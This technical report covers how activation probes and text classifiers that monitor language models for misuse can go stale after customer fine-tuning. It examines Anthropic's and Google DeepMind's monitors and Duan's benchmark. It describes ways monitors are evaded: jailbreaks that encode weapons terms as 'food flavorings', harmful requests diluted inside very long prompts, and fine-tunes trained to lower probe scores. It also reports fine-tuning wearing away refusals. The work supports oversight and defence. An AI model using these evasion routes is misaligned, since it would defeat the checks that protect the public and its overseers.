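# Keeping activation monitors and safety checks valid on customers' fine-tuned models

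## Fine-tuning services, activation monitors and what a guarantee covers

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a new and usually much smaller set of examples, to give it a style, format or skill it lacked. Some AI developers sell this as a service. A customer, such as a bank or a software firm, sends in its own examples, and the developer trains a private version of one of its language models on them and runs it for the customer. Developers also watch their models for misuse, in some cases with activation monitors, which are classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a request and flag requests or behaviour that look harmful. A developer tests such a monitor on its own model but may never have tested it on the customer's fine-tuned version.

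### From training file to hosted model

Customers use the service through a fine-tuning API. They supply the training data, while the provider keeps and runs the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what a model does. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, written for a platform OpenAI is now winding down, describes a typical sequence. The customer writes a file of example prompts with the answers the model should give, uploads it, chooses a starting model and creates a training job. A job needs at least ten examples, and OpenAI reports improvements with 50 to 100. When training ends, the customer receives an ID for the new model and can call it like any other OpenAI model. The starting model may itself be a fine-tune, so a derived model (the customer's version) can be several generations removed from the source model that the provider built and tested.

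Supervised fine-tuning, the method just described, trains the model to reproduce the answers in the file. Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and trains the model towards the better one (OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* guide). In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces many answers to a task and training favours those that score best (OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide).

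Full fine-tuning updates every weight, so it leaves a complete second copy of the model to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, avoids this by freezing each original weight matrix W₀ and adding the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, and B and A share an inner dimension (the rank) of 16, then W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold about 131,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA cut the file for one fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions, including the original model they share, therefore fit in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduces the memory needed for training by storing the frozen weights at only four bits each and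 training the LoRA matrices on top. It fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, a job that ordinarily needed more than 780 gigabytes.

"Small" refers to the number of trained parameters. The product BA acts on every input, and all later layers work on the altered result, so file size is a poor guide to how far the model's activations have moved.

### What a probe reads

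A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a correction and adds it to the list. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are activations. The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, which reduces those values to one score:

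score = w·x + b

Here x is the vector of activations, w is a vector of the same length and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples so that harmful cases score high and harmless ones low, and the monitor flags any case whose score reaches a chosen threshold. The monitor in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) takes x from the last token of the prompt, while other probes average activations over the whole text.

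Activation monitors are attractive because they need little extra computation. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) put probes on layer 31 of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, to detect conversations that could lead to significant real-world harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the same task. They used roughly a millionth of the computation because the monitored model had already produced the activations while answering.

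The probe is tied to the source model because its vector w is a direction in that model's activation space. Fine-tuning can move the activations relative to that direction. A derived model with the same architecture still produces a vector of the right length at the right layer, so the old probe runs without an error and returns a normal-looking score. An operator who does not retest the probe would get no warning if it had become less accurate.

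### AUC and recall at a fixed false-positive rate

Research on monitors relies mainly on two metrics, which measure different things. One is AUC (or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that strictly preserves that order leaves it unchanged. *proxymate* (2026), a work on statistical inference from proxy measurements, includes a short proof of this.

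A deployed monitor needs a threshold, though, and AUC doesn't measure performance at any particular one. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate does. The threshold is set so that the monitor flags only, say, 1% of harmless cases, and recall is the share of harmful cases it flags at that threshold. Low false-positive rates matter because nearly all traffic is harmless. Even at 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day produces ten thousand false alarms.

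A probe with a high AUC can still perform poorly at low false-positive rates. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues favoured averaged an AUC above 0.95 on their development data, yet at a 1% false-positive rate their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, against 55% for the best language-model monitor. They concluded that neither was good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could still serve as a first filter before a check that takes more compute. For the same reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues replaced ordinary AUC with a version that gives more weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10% in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a study of jailbreak detection at Anthropic.

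### The parts of a guarantee

A monitoring guarantee is a claim that a given monitor catches at least a stated share of harmful cases at a stated false-alarm rate. A full guarantee might be: "On general chat traffic, this probe, reading layer 20 of this version of the model with a threshold of 0.33, catches at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons and flags no more than 1% of harmless requests." The two percentages are test results that apply to this particular combination of monitor, threshold, model and traffic.

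Fine-tuning produces a derived model with different weights. If the provider keeps the original probe and threshold, which makes the monitor a frozen monitor, nobody has measured how it performs on those weights, so the guarantee has no evidence behind it for the derived model. The monitor may still perform as well as before, or its performance may have dropped, in which case it is stale. The provider can find out only through revalidation, which means measuring the monitor again on the derived model.

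Traffic usually changes as well, since a hospital that fine-tunes a model on clinical notes will then send it clinical notes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) held the underlying models fixed and tested probes that tell correct medical answers from wrong ones, first in textbook prose and then in other styles, such as a patient's wording or a clinician's note. At a fixed cutoff, accuracy ranged from 64% to 74% on the textbook style and from 54% to 68% on the others. A threshold tuned on one style did not transfer to another, even where AUC did. A provider that revalidates a customer's model on its own standard test prompts therefore accounts for the change in the model but not the change in traffic.

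### Refusals, monitors and text classifiers

A customer's fine-tune can disturb three safeguards: the activation monitor, the model's own refusals, and the text classifier, which is a separate model that reads the prompt and response.

Developers train refusals into a model's weights, and further training can wear them away even if the training file contains no harmful examples. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical case, in which a company fine-tunes a model on medical, legal or coding data and the result complies with requests that the source model refused. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports results for two safety-trained versions of Llama 3 that at first complied with none of the harmful requests in the test. After full fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, the attack success rate was 59.6% for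 one and 85.7% for the other. The useful skills that the models had acquired declined far less, so a customer who checks only whether the model still does its job could easily miss the loss of refusals.

A probe can keep working while refusals weaken, and the reverse is also possible. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) cites two studies of quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision. One found that the rankings produced by probes barely changed, while the other found that refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points at four bits. The studies measured different things in different experiments, so they don't prove that both effects occur in one model, but they are reason enough to test refusals and monitors separately.

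The text classifier is easier to keep valid because fine-tuning the customer's model doesn't change the classifier's weights. Duan notes that classifiers of this kind are easier to reuse across models for the same reason. But fine-tuning does change the text they receive. If the fine-tuned model answers in a company's private jargon, in long blocks of structured data or, in a hostile case, in a cipher, the classifier has to judge outputs unlike those in its original test.

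### A shifted score

Suppose that scores on the source model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that the mean is 2 for harmful cases and −2 for harmless ones. To flag 1% of harmless cases, the provider sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, at 0.33. The mean for harmful cases is 1.67 above that threshold, so the monitor catches about 95% of them. The AUC depends on the gap between the means and is Φ(4/√2), or 0.998, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

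Now a customer fine-tunes the model, which shifts every activation vector by the same amount δ. Each score changes by w·δ, say −1.5. Harmful cases now centre on 0.5 and harmless ones on −3.5. The gap is still 4, so AUC is still 0.998. But the threshold is still 0.33, just below the new centre of the harmful cases, so the monitor catches only 57% of them.

The table compares this shift with two other changes, one in the opposite direction and one that brings the two groups closer together. The last column gives the recall after the provider adjusts the threshold to restore a 1% false-positive rate.

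| Change to the scores | AUC | Recall, old threshold | False positives, old threshold | Recall, threshold re-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (source model) | 0.998 | 95% | 1% | 95% |
| All fall by 1.5 | 0.998 | 57% | under 0.01% | 95% |
| All rise by 1.5 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 20% | 95% |
| Means move to 1 and −1 | 0.921 | 75% | 9% | 37% |

The fall is the most awkward for an operator, because alarms become rarer and the system looks better behaved. "Recall at a 1% false-positive rate" also becomes ambiguous, because it depends on which threshold is used. An evaluator who picks a new threshold on the derived model will report 95%, while the monitor running on the customer's traffic, with its old threshold, catches 57%. A guarantee about a frozen monitor has to use the threshold in service.

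Resetting the threshold corrects a uniform shift in scores but does little for a weakened signal. Varshney found the same with artificial scores. A pure shift left AUC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, close to guessing. Refitting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift, but only 17% to 37% of the accuracy lost to a weakened signal.

Real models show the same pattern. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes for harmful prompts on one version of an open-weight model, set the threshold at 1% false positives, and applied the probes and threshold unchanged to a later version. In the closest match to the worked example, an update of Mistral-7B-Instruct, detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.973. That release also changed the model's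 configuration, so the new weights may not be the whole cause. It was the only one of 18 comparisons in which the monitor became markedly more permissive. In ten others, the false-positive rate at least doubled, in the worst case from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC moved by no more than 0.006 in any of the 18.

Most of those updates were developers' own releases, which are poor proxies for a customer's fine-tuning job. Shire and Kim's LoRA fine-tunes of a single Mistral model are closer, and their effect depended heavily on the training data. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset. The damage did not increase steadily with longer training. A provider therefore could not safely approve a job without checking the monitor just because the job was short or meant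 to make the model safer.

Shire and Kim advise measuring the false-positive rate again after every update, which only requires running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model. In their main tests, resetting the threshold on a thousand such prompts brought the rate back to within a few per cent of its target. Harmless prompts cannot show how many harmful ones the monitor now misses, however. In a deliberate attack, Shire and Kim trained updates to lower the monitor's scores for a single category of harm. For one of the three categories they tried, detection dropped by at least ten percentage points in three of five runs. Overall AUC and the check on harmless prompts did not reveal the drop, but a reserve of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category did. The attack requires control over the training procedure, which a customer who only uploads a file does not have. Even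 so, guaranteeing recall requires testing on harmful prompts, whoever prepared the fine-tune.

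## The monitors Anthropic and Google built for their own models

In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a detailed account of a monitor for their own models. Anthropic's monitor checks conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's monitor checks prompts to Gemini for attempted cyberattacks. Both combine a probe with a language model that reads the text. Each required extensive testing on one model, and a provider would have to repeat or replace that testing for each customer's fine-tuned model.

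### Anthropic's probe and text classifier

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used two classifiers that read text rather than activations, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of its later work, the first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

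Attackers then found ways to make harmful answers look harmless on their own, for example by telling Claude to call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computing power than the two classifiers it replaced.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the cost down by putting a probe in front. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, a linear probe computes a score at each token from the model's activations. One stray token can score high by accident, so the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens. As long as the average stays below a threshold, the answer goes out with no further check. If it crosses the threshold, the exchange goes to a text classifier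 that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The system then combines the two scores and decides whether to block the answer:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The probe itself adds negligible computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate classifier with four billion weights.

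Such a probe is hard to train because it must judge an answer before the answer is complete. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give weapons instructions, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. The researchers instead weighted the training error at each token in proportion to exp(z/τ), where z is the probe's smoothed score at that token and τ controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Low-scoring tokens then count for almost nothing, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with little penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer counts heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm cuts off everything after it.

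In an earlier experiment on Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers ran the probe and the text classifiers on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information. They set each monitor to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The probe alone almost matched the Haiku classifier, and averaging their scores worked better than using either one because they tended to make different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. These false alarms would be far more common with a drug company's fine-tuned model, which would get many laboratory questions, than with a general chatbot.

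### Which figures describe the system with the probe

The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference's website gives different figures from those in the published proceedings, and Anthropic's summary expresses the computational overhead in a third way.

| Account | Computing cost | Refusal rate | Red-teaming | Probe in the final system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, proceedings | 40 times lower than the exchange classifier's | 0.05% | Over 1,700 hours | Yes |
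| *Constitutional Classifiers++*, website abstract | 5.4 times lower than the exchange classifier's | 0.036% | Over 560,000 queries | No, only explored |
| Anthropic, summary | About 1% on top of the model's own cost | 0.05% | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | Yes |

The website abstract evidently describes an intermediate design, in which a small text classifier did the first screening, since the full paper reports the same refusal rate and saving for that design. Neither figure should be quoted for the system with the probe.

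The two overhead figures for the probe system are compatible. In the full paper, its overhead is 3.5% of the older classifiers' 23.7%, or about 0.8%. Anthropic's "roughly 1%" is for a hypothetical case in which the system is "applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic", but the model it actually guarded was Sonnet 4.5.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, which normally means that the system scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic presents this rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% measured for its original classifiers in 2025. However, the researchers' re-implementation of the old system refused only 0.073% of production traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The probe clearly reduced the compute needed, but the intermediate design without it refused less traffic than either the final system or the re-implementation.

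Anthropic offered outside red-teamers bounties of up to $35,000 to get eight forbidden questions answered. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. In 1,736 hours, the attackers found one such vulnerability and no universal jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. That is a good result, but a single success is weak evidence for a ranking. At the old system's rate of 0.019 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7. If attempts were independent, that rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance.

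Anthropic validated one probe, paired with one text classifier, on Claude Sonnet 4.5, at settings that escalated 5.5% of a month's traffic and refused 0.05%. The red-teaming shows how much effort people needed to break that combination through prompts. It doesn't measure the share of harmful requests in ordinary traffic that the system catches, so even for Sonnet 4.5 the published results don't fully guarantee that the monitoring works.

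The component experiments used Sonnet 4, while the deployment used Sonnet 4.5. The researchers do not report running the older probe unchanged on the newer model, which would have shown how a frozen monitor performs after a model change. Their closest advice is to test classifiers end to end across the different environments in which they run. During development, bugs in the surrounding infrastructure had acted as effective jailbreaks.

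### Gemini's probes and very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect cyber misuse in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only the user's input, at a single layer halfway through the model. Cyber misuse is hard to detect because a defender checking code for weaknesses asks much the same questions as an attacker. The training set contained 3,175 prompts, nearly all short.

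Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and simple probes missed most harmful requests hidden in long prompts. The researchers filled prompts with code repositories and put a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99.13% of these attacks, because a request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of the average in a prompt of 900,000. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 87.88%.

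Cunningham and colleagues had already noticed in 2025 that averaging dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. They instead took a moving average along the text and used its highest value as the final score. On Gemini, this method caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts, because a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances for a harmless passage to score high.

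The design that Kramár and colleagues selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest average. Harmful words are then weighted only against nearby words, and a single odd token is less likely to set off an alarm. The table compares this design with the alternatives. The last column covers attacks that another Gemini model rewrote as stories to disguise them.

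| Monitor | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 0.5% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 13.55% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.17% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
| Selected probe, trained on short prompts | 1.23% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
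| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 0.7% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the new design but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Neither approach solved the problem of deliberately disguised attacks. The selected probe missed twice as many rewritten attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers acknowledge that their techniques do little against an attacker who adapts to the monitor.

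These figures also depend on how the researchers weighted different errors. They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data, giving a weight of 50 to a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 to a missed attack and 2 to a false alarm on a harmless security question. Earlier, they had given missed attacks a weight of 1, but they raised it because the probes were missing too many. With the lower weight, the selected design, on the same underlying model, flagged 0.21% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 9.96% of long attacks instead of 3.03% and 69.61% of disguised ones instead of 42.46%.

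To improve on the probe alone, Kramár and colleagues paired it with an ordinary Gemini model prompted to judge whether the input is an attack. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as an attack if it is above an upper one. Prompts with scores in between go to the Gemini model, whose verdict is final. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best setting referred about 8% of prompts according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The combination made fewer weighted errors than either part alone, and a version of it beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

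Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed Google DeepMind's deployment of cyber-misuse probes in "user-facing instances of Gemini". They don't identify the deployed design, its threshold or the versions of Gemini it monitors. Their published validation covers only inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mixture of real traffic, expert-written prompts and synthetic attacks. They also tested their designs on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model, using twelve unrelated classification tasks. They trained new probes for it, so the results support the designs but not the reuse of a trained probe on different weights.

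### When a customer changes the weights

Neither company appears to have stated publicly that these monitors run on customers' fine-tuned models, and neither account reports a test on such a model. The term "user-facing instances" may or may not include them. Even if the monitors run on them, the published results apply to the source models.

A text classifier has an advantage on fine-tuned models because it needs no retraining, whereas a probe needs revalidation. Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate Claude's output more easily than its internal representations. But the red-teaming behind that argument used attackers who could only prompt a fixed model, and a customer who fine-tunes the model changes the weights that produce those representations.

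Putting a text classifier behind the probe doesn't fully remove this dependence. In Anthropic's design, an exchange that scores below the probe's threshold never reaches the classifier, even if its text is plainly harmful. Cunningham and colleagues warned in 2025 that an attacker who fools the first stage of such a system avoids the stronger second stage. A stale probe could let harmful exchanges skip the classifier in the same way, without anyone trying to fool it. It also distorts the final score of exchanges that do reach the classifier. If fine-tuning lowers the probe's score by 2, the final score falls by 1.1, and the classifier's score must be about 2.4 higher to compensate. In Google's design, the prompted model's verdict replaces the probe's score, so an error in the probe affects only whether a prompt is sent to that model. But the system treats a prompt that scores above the upper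 threshold as an attack without sending it there, so a probe whose scores have drifted upwards would directly cause false alarms.

The share of traffic sent to the second stage can warn an operator that fine-tuning has shifted the probe's scores, without any need to label conversations. Suppose the scores on harmless traffic follow a normal distribution and 5.5% of them exceed the threshold. If fine-tuning lowers every score by one standard deviation, only about 0.5% will exceed it. If it raises them by the same amount, about 27% will, and the second stage will cost about five times as much. A low rate could also come from a customer whose users only ask about invoices, so the provider should run the same stored prompts through the source model and the derived model to tell whether the probe or the traffic has changed.

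The text classifier is weak on unfamiliar output. Anthropic's exchange classifier can recognise "food flavorings" as a code because the user's instructions to use that code are part of the conversation. If a customer trains the code into the model, the instructions are in the training file, which the classifier may never receive. Prompting a model to disguise its output also tends to make it worse at its task. With some jailbreaks, Claude's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 74% to 32%. A model trained to use a code might lose less. Monitoring text is also not always safer. Kramár and colleagues cite an experiment in which probes defended better than language models against attacks written in cipher.

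A provider could avoid the shifted activations by also running each customer conversation through the unchanged source model, on which the original probe was tested, and applying the probe there. But the provider would have to pay to run a second large model on every conversation, losing the saving that made probes attractive, and the source model might not be able to interpret a code that only the fine-tuned version had learned.

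## A benchmark of unchanged probes on fine-tuned models

In June 2026, Duan published the kind of test that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's accounts lack, using small open-weight models instead of Claude or Gemini. Duan trained probes on a source model, compressed or fine-tuned the model, and then tested the same probes again. Compression did little harm. Fine-tuning often made the probes much worse, but mainly by moving the signal they read. A repair that needs no labelled data worked on every damaged probe Duan tried it on.

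### Two models, four monitors and twelve updates

The source models were Gemma-2-2B-it from Google and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from Alibaba, chat models with roughly two and seven billion weights. For each, Duan trained linear probes to make four yes-or-no judgements about a prompt:

- The harmfulness monitor learned from WildGuardMix, a public dataset of prompts labelled as harmful or harmless.
- The personal-data monitor flags prompts that contain personal information.
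- The refusal monitor separates the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 test questions, from safe ones that sound similar, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Despite its name, it doesn't record whether the model refuses.
- The high-stakes monitor learned from synthetic prompts built from templates, with low-stakes and high-stakes versions of the same topics.

Each monitor had up to 1,000 prompts, 70% for training and 30% for testing. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt, at one of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24). Duan trained five probes for every layer, each on a different random sample of the training prompts.

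Five of the twelve updates are forms of quantisation, and the other seven are fine-tunes. For each model, Duan trained three LoRA adapters: one on general instructions, one on safety and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal data. Duan tested each adapter both separate from the original weights and merged into them. The seventh fine-tune used QLoRA to train on safety data on top of a four-bit model. The safety and privacy training sets did not overlap with the data for the corresponding monitors.

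Duan's full design has 2,880 cells, each a combination of one of 2 models, 4 monitors, 12 updates, 6 layers and 5 random samples ("seeds"). The cell is the unit of measurement. Duan completed only 2,520 cells because three of the quantisation methods had no public Gemma version.

Before the main run, Duan defined two kinds of damage. A cell has a big drop if AUC falls by 0.05 or more, and an operational failure if AUC ends up below 0.70, the level below which Duan considers the probe unusable. For example, a fall from 0.95 to 0.90 is a big drop, and it doubles the chance that the probe scores a random harmless prompt above a random harmful one, from 5% to 10%. Duan counted only cells where the probe had an AUC of at least 0.75 on the source model, and all 2,520 qualified.

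### Quantisation compared with fine-tuning

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | AUC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only, GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations, W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
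| LoRA, adapter merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast does not depend on the 0.05 cut-off. With any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, Duan found big drops in fewer than 7% of quantised cells and more than 35% of cells for every kind of fine-tuning. Duan's explanation is that engineers design quantisation methods to keep a model's outputs the same, and this seems to keep the activations nearly unchanged too. Fine-tuning has no such constraint, since its purpose is to change the outputs.

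A separate adapter and a merged one compute the same function apart from rounding, and they damaged almost exactly the same cells. The damage therefore comes from the change in the weights, so a provider can't avoid it by keeping a customer's adapter in a separate file. Because the two sets of results match so closely, the merged results add little independent evidence to the LoRA results.

Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging condition and suggests that adapting an already quantised model is riskier than quantisation alone. The averages in the table don't isolate that effect, because the LoRA figures cover general, safety and privacy training, while the QLoRA figure covers only safety training, which did the most damage to the harmfulness monitor. Some of the gap between 43% and 54% may therefore come from the training data.

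Fine-tuning damaged probes at most depths, and QLoRA did the most damage around the middle layers. Moving a probe to another layer is therefore not a reliable fix.

### Large differences between monitors

Duan's results for each monitor combine quantised and fine-tuned models, and quantised models make up a third of the cells. Quantisation caused only 16 of the 768 big drops, and none of those 16 affected the high-stakes monitor. The published counts therefore determine the rates for fine-tunes alone to within a few percentage points, and the table gives them beside the combined rates.

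| Monitor | Median AUC on source model | Big drops, all updates | Big drops, fine-tunes only | Median AUC loss, all updates | Median recall loss at 1% false positives, all updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% | 0.089 | 0.067 |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| High-stakes | 0.983 | 21% | 31% | 0.014 | 0.117 |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% | 0.005 | 0.033 |

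The operational failures are even more concentrated. All 231 came from fine-tunes, and 179 came from the personal-data monitor, which therefore accounts for most of the overall failure rate of 13.75%. That monitor fell below 0.70 in 43% of its fine-tuned cells, compared with 4% for the other three monitors combined. It started closer to the threshold, at 0.85, so a loss of just over 0.15 was enough to fail, whereas the harmfulness monitor would have to lose about 0.25.

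Duan offers two possible reasons for the personal-data monitor's weakness. First, the presence of a name or a number is a narrow feature of the text, and a model may represent it in directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Second, training a model to remove personal data may change exactly what the probe reads. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC under each of three fine-tunes in Duan's repair experiment, and only one of them involved privacy training.

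The refusal monitor barely degraded even after safety training, and Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour need not spoil the monitor for it. A partial repeat of the experiment casts doubt on how general that is. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained ordinary probes on XSTest at the same six layers, then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The probes lost an average of 0.05 to 0.08 of AUC on Qwen2.5-7B, which Duan also used, and 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. By comparison, the refusal monitor's median losses in Duan's repair experiment were between 0.001 and 0.010.

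The difference may lie in the training examples, but neither study tests this. In both, quantisation does less harm than fine-tuning. A provider should still retest a monitor even if it held up best in one benchmark.

### Small losses in AUC, larger losses in recall

The harmfulness monitor's median AUC loss was 0.024, less than half of what counts as a big drop. But its median recall loss at a 1% false-positive rate was 0.10, which means missing ten more of every hundred harmful prompts. The gap between the two losses was larger for the high-stakes monitor, which lost 0.014 in AUC and 0.117 in recall.

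The few highest-scoring harmless prompts determine the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate but barely affect AUC. If their scores rise, the threshold must rise too, and many harmful prompts can fall below it. By recall at a 1% false-positive rate, the personal-data monitor is no longer the most damaged of the four, although it still loses the most recall at 5%.

The recall figures are rough because the test sets are small. A test set of 300 prompts contains about 150 harmless ones, so a 1% false-positive rate allows one false alarm. XSTest is smaller, and 1% of its safe test prompts is less than one prompt. The medians also include the quantised models, so the typical recall loss after fine-tuning is probably larger than the table shows.

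Shire and Kim point out that Duan did not report the false-positive rate at the old threshold, so the benchmark cannot show a uniform shift in scores like the one in the worked example. A cell that Duan counts as undamaged could still be unsafe to run at its old threshold.

### Drift or erasure

A frozen probe can fail after fine-tuning for two reasons. The training may have erased the signal, so that harmful and harmless prompts no longer differ in the activations at the probe's layer. Or the signal may have drifted, so that the prompts still differ, but along a direction the probe does not measure. A provider can correct for drift but would need a different monitor if the signal were erased.

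To find out which had happened, Duan trained new probes on the changed models' activations, using labelled prompts, and calculated how much of the lost AUC they regained:

recovery = (AUC of new probe − AUC of frozen probe) / (AUC on source model − AUC of frozen probe)

A value of 0 means the new probe is no better than the frozen one, and a value of 1 means complete recovery. The median over 42 cells was 0.981. At the median, a monitor that had fallen from 0.85 to 0.71 would return to about 0.847.

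This is good evidence that drift explains the typical case. It is weaker evidence for the worst cases, because fine-tuning caused 752 big drops and Duan reports only a median over 42 cells. A new probe can also succeed by learning something else that correlates with the label, such as a style of wording. High recovery therefore shows only that a linear probe can still separate the prompts, not that the model represents harm as it did before.

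Other studies also support drift. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features. They propose that a base model's features remain relevant after fine-tuning but become active in a different pattern. Shire and Kim found that refitting a probe on the updated model changed its AUC by a median of only 0.002 across 16 sets of layers. If the signal had been lost, the AUC would have fallen clearly.

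Duan also checked whether the damage came from reading the prompt's last token. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The sample is small, but the result is relevant to monitors such as Anthropic's, which score an answer while Claude is writing it. If it holds more widely, the main benchmark understates the risk to such monitors.

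### Realignment without labels

If fine-tuning has only moved the signal, a provider can try to move it back. The provider runs the same prompts through the source model and the derived model, recording for each prompt the source model's activation x and the derived model's activation x′. The provider then fits a matrix A that brings Ax′ as close as possible to x, and the frozen probe scores Ax′ instead of x′. Nobody has to label the prompts as harmful or harmless, because the fitting target is the source model's activation.

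The result is cheap to run. The realigned score is

w·(Ax′) + b = (Aᵀw)·x′ + b

so the provider can compute Aᵀw once and use it as the weight vector of an ordinary linear probe on the derived model. In effect, realignment trains a new probe to imitate the old one's scores. It therefore also copies the old probe's mistakes, and it can't teach the monitor about kinds of harm that the original missed.

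Duan does not say how to fit A. Shire and Kim tried two standard methods. Ridge regression allows any matrix but penalises large entries. The orthogonal Procrustes method allows only rotations and reflections. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) defines it as finding the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖, where the matching rows of X and Y are the paired activations. R preserves distances and angles, so the method suits a fine-tune that has mainly rotated the activation space. Ridge regression can also correct stretching, but it can fit noise more easily.

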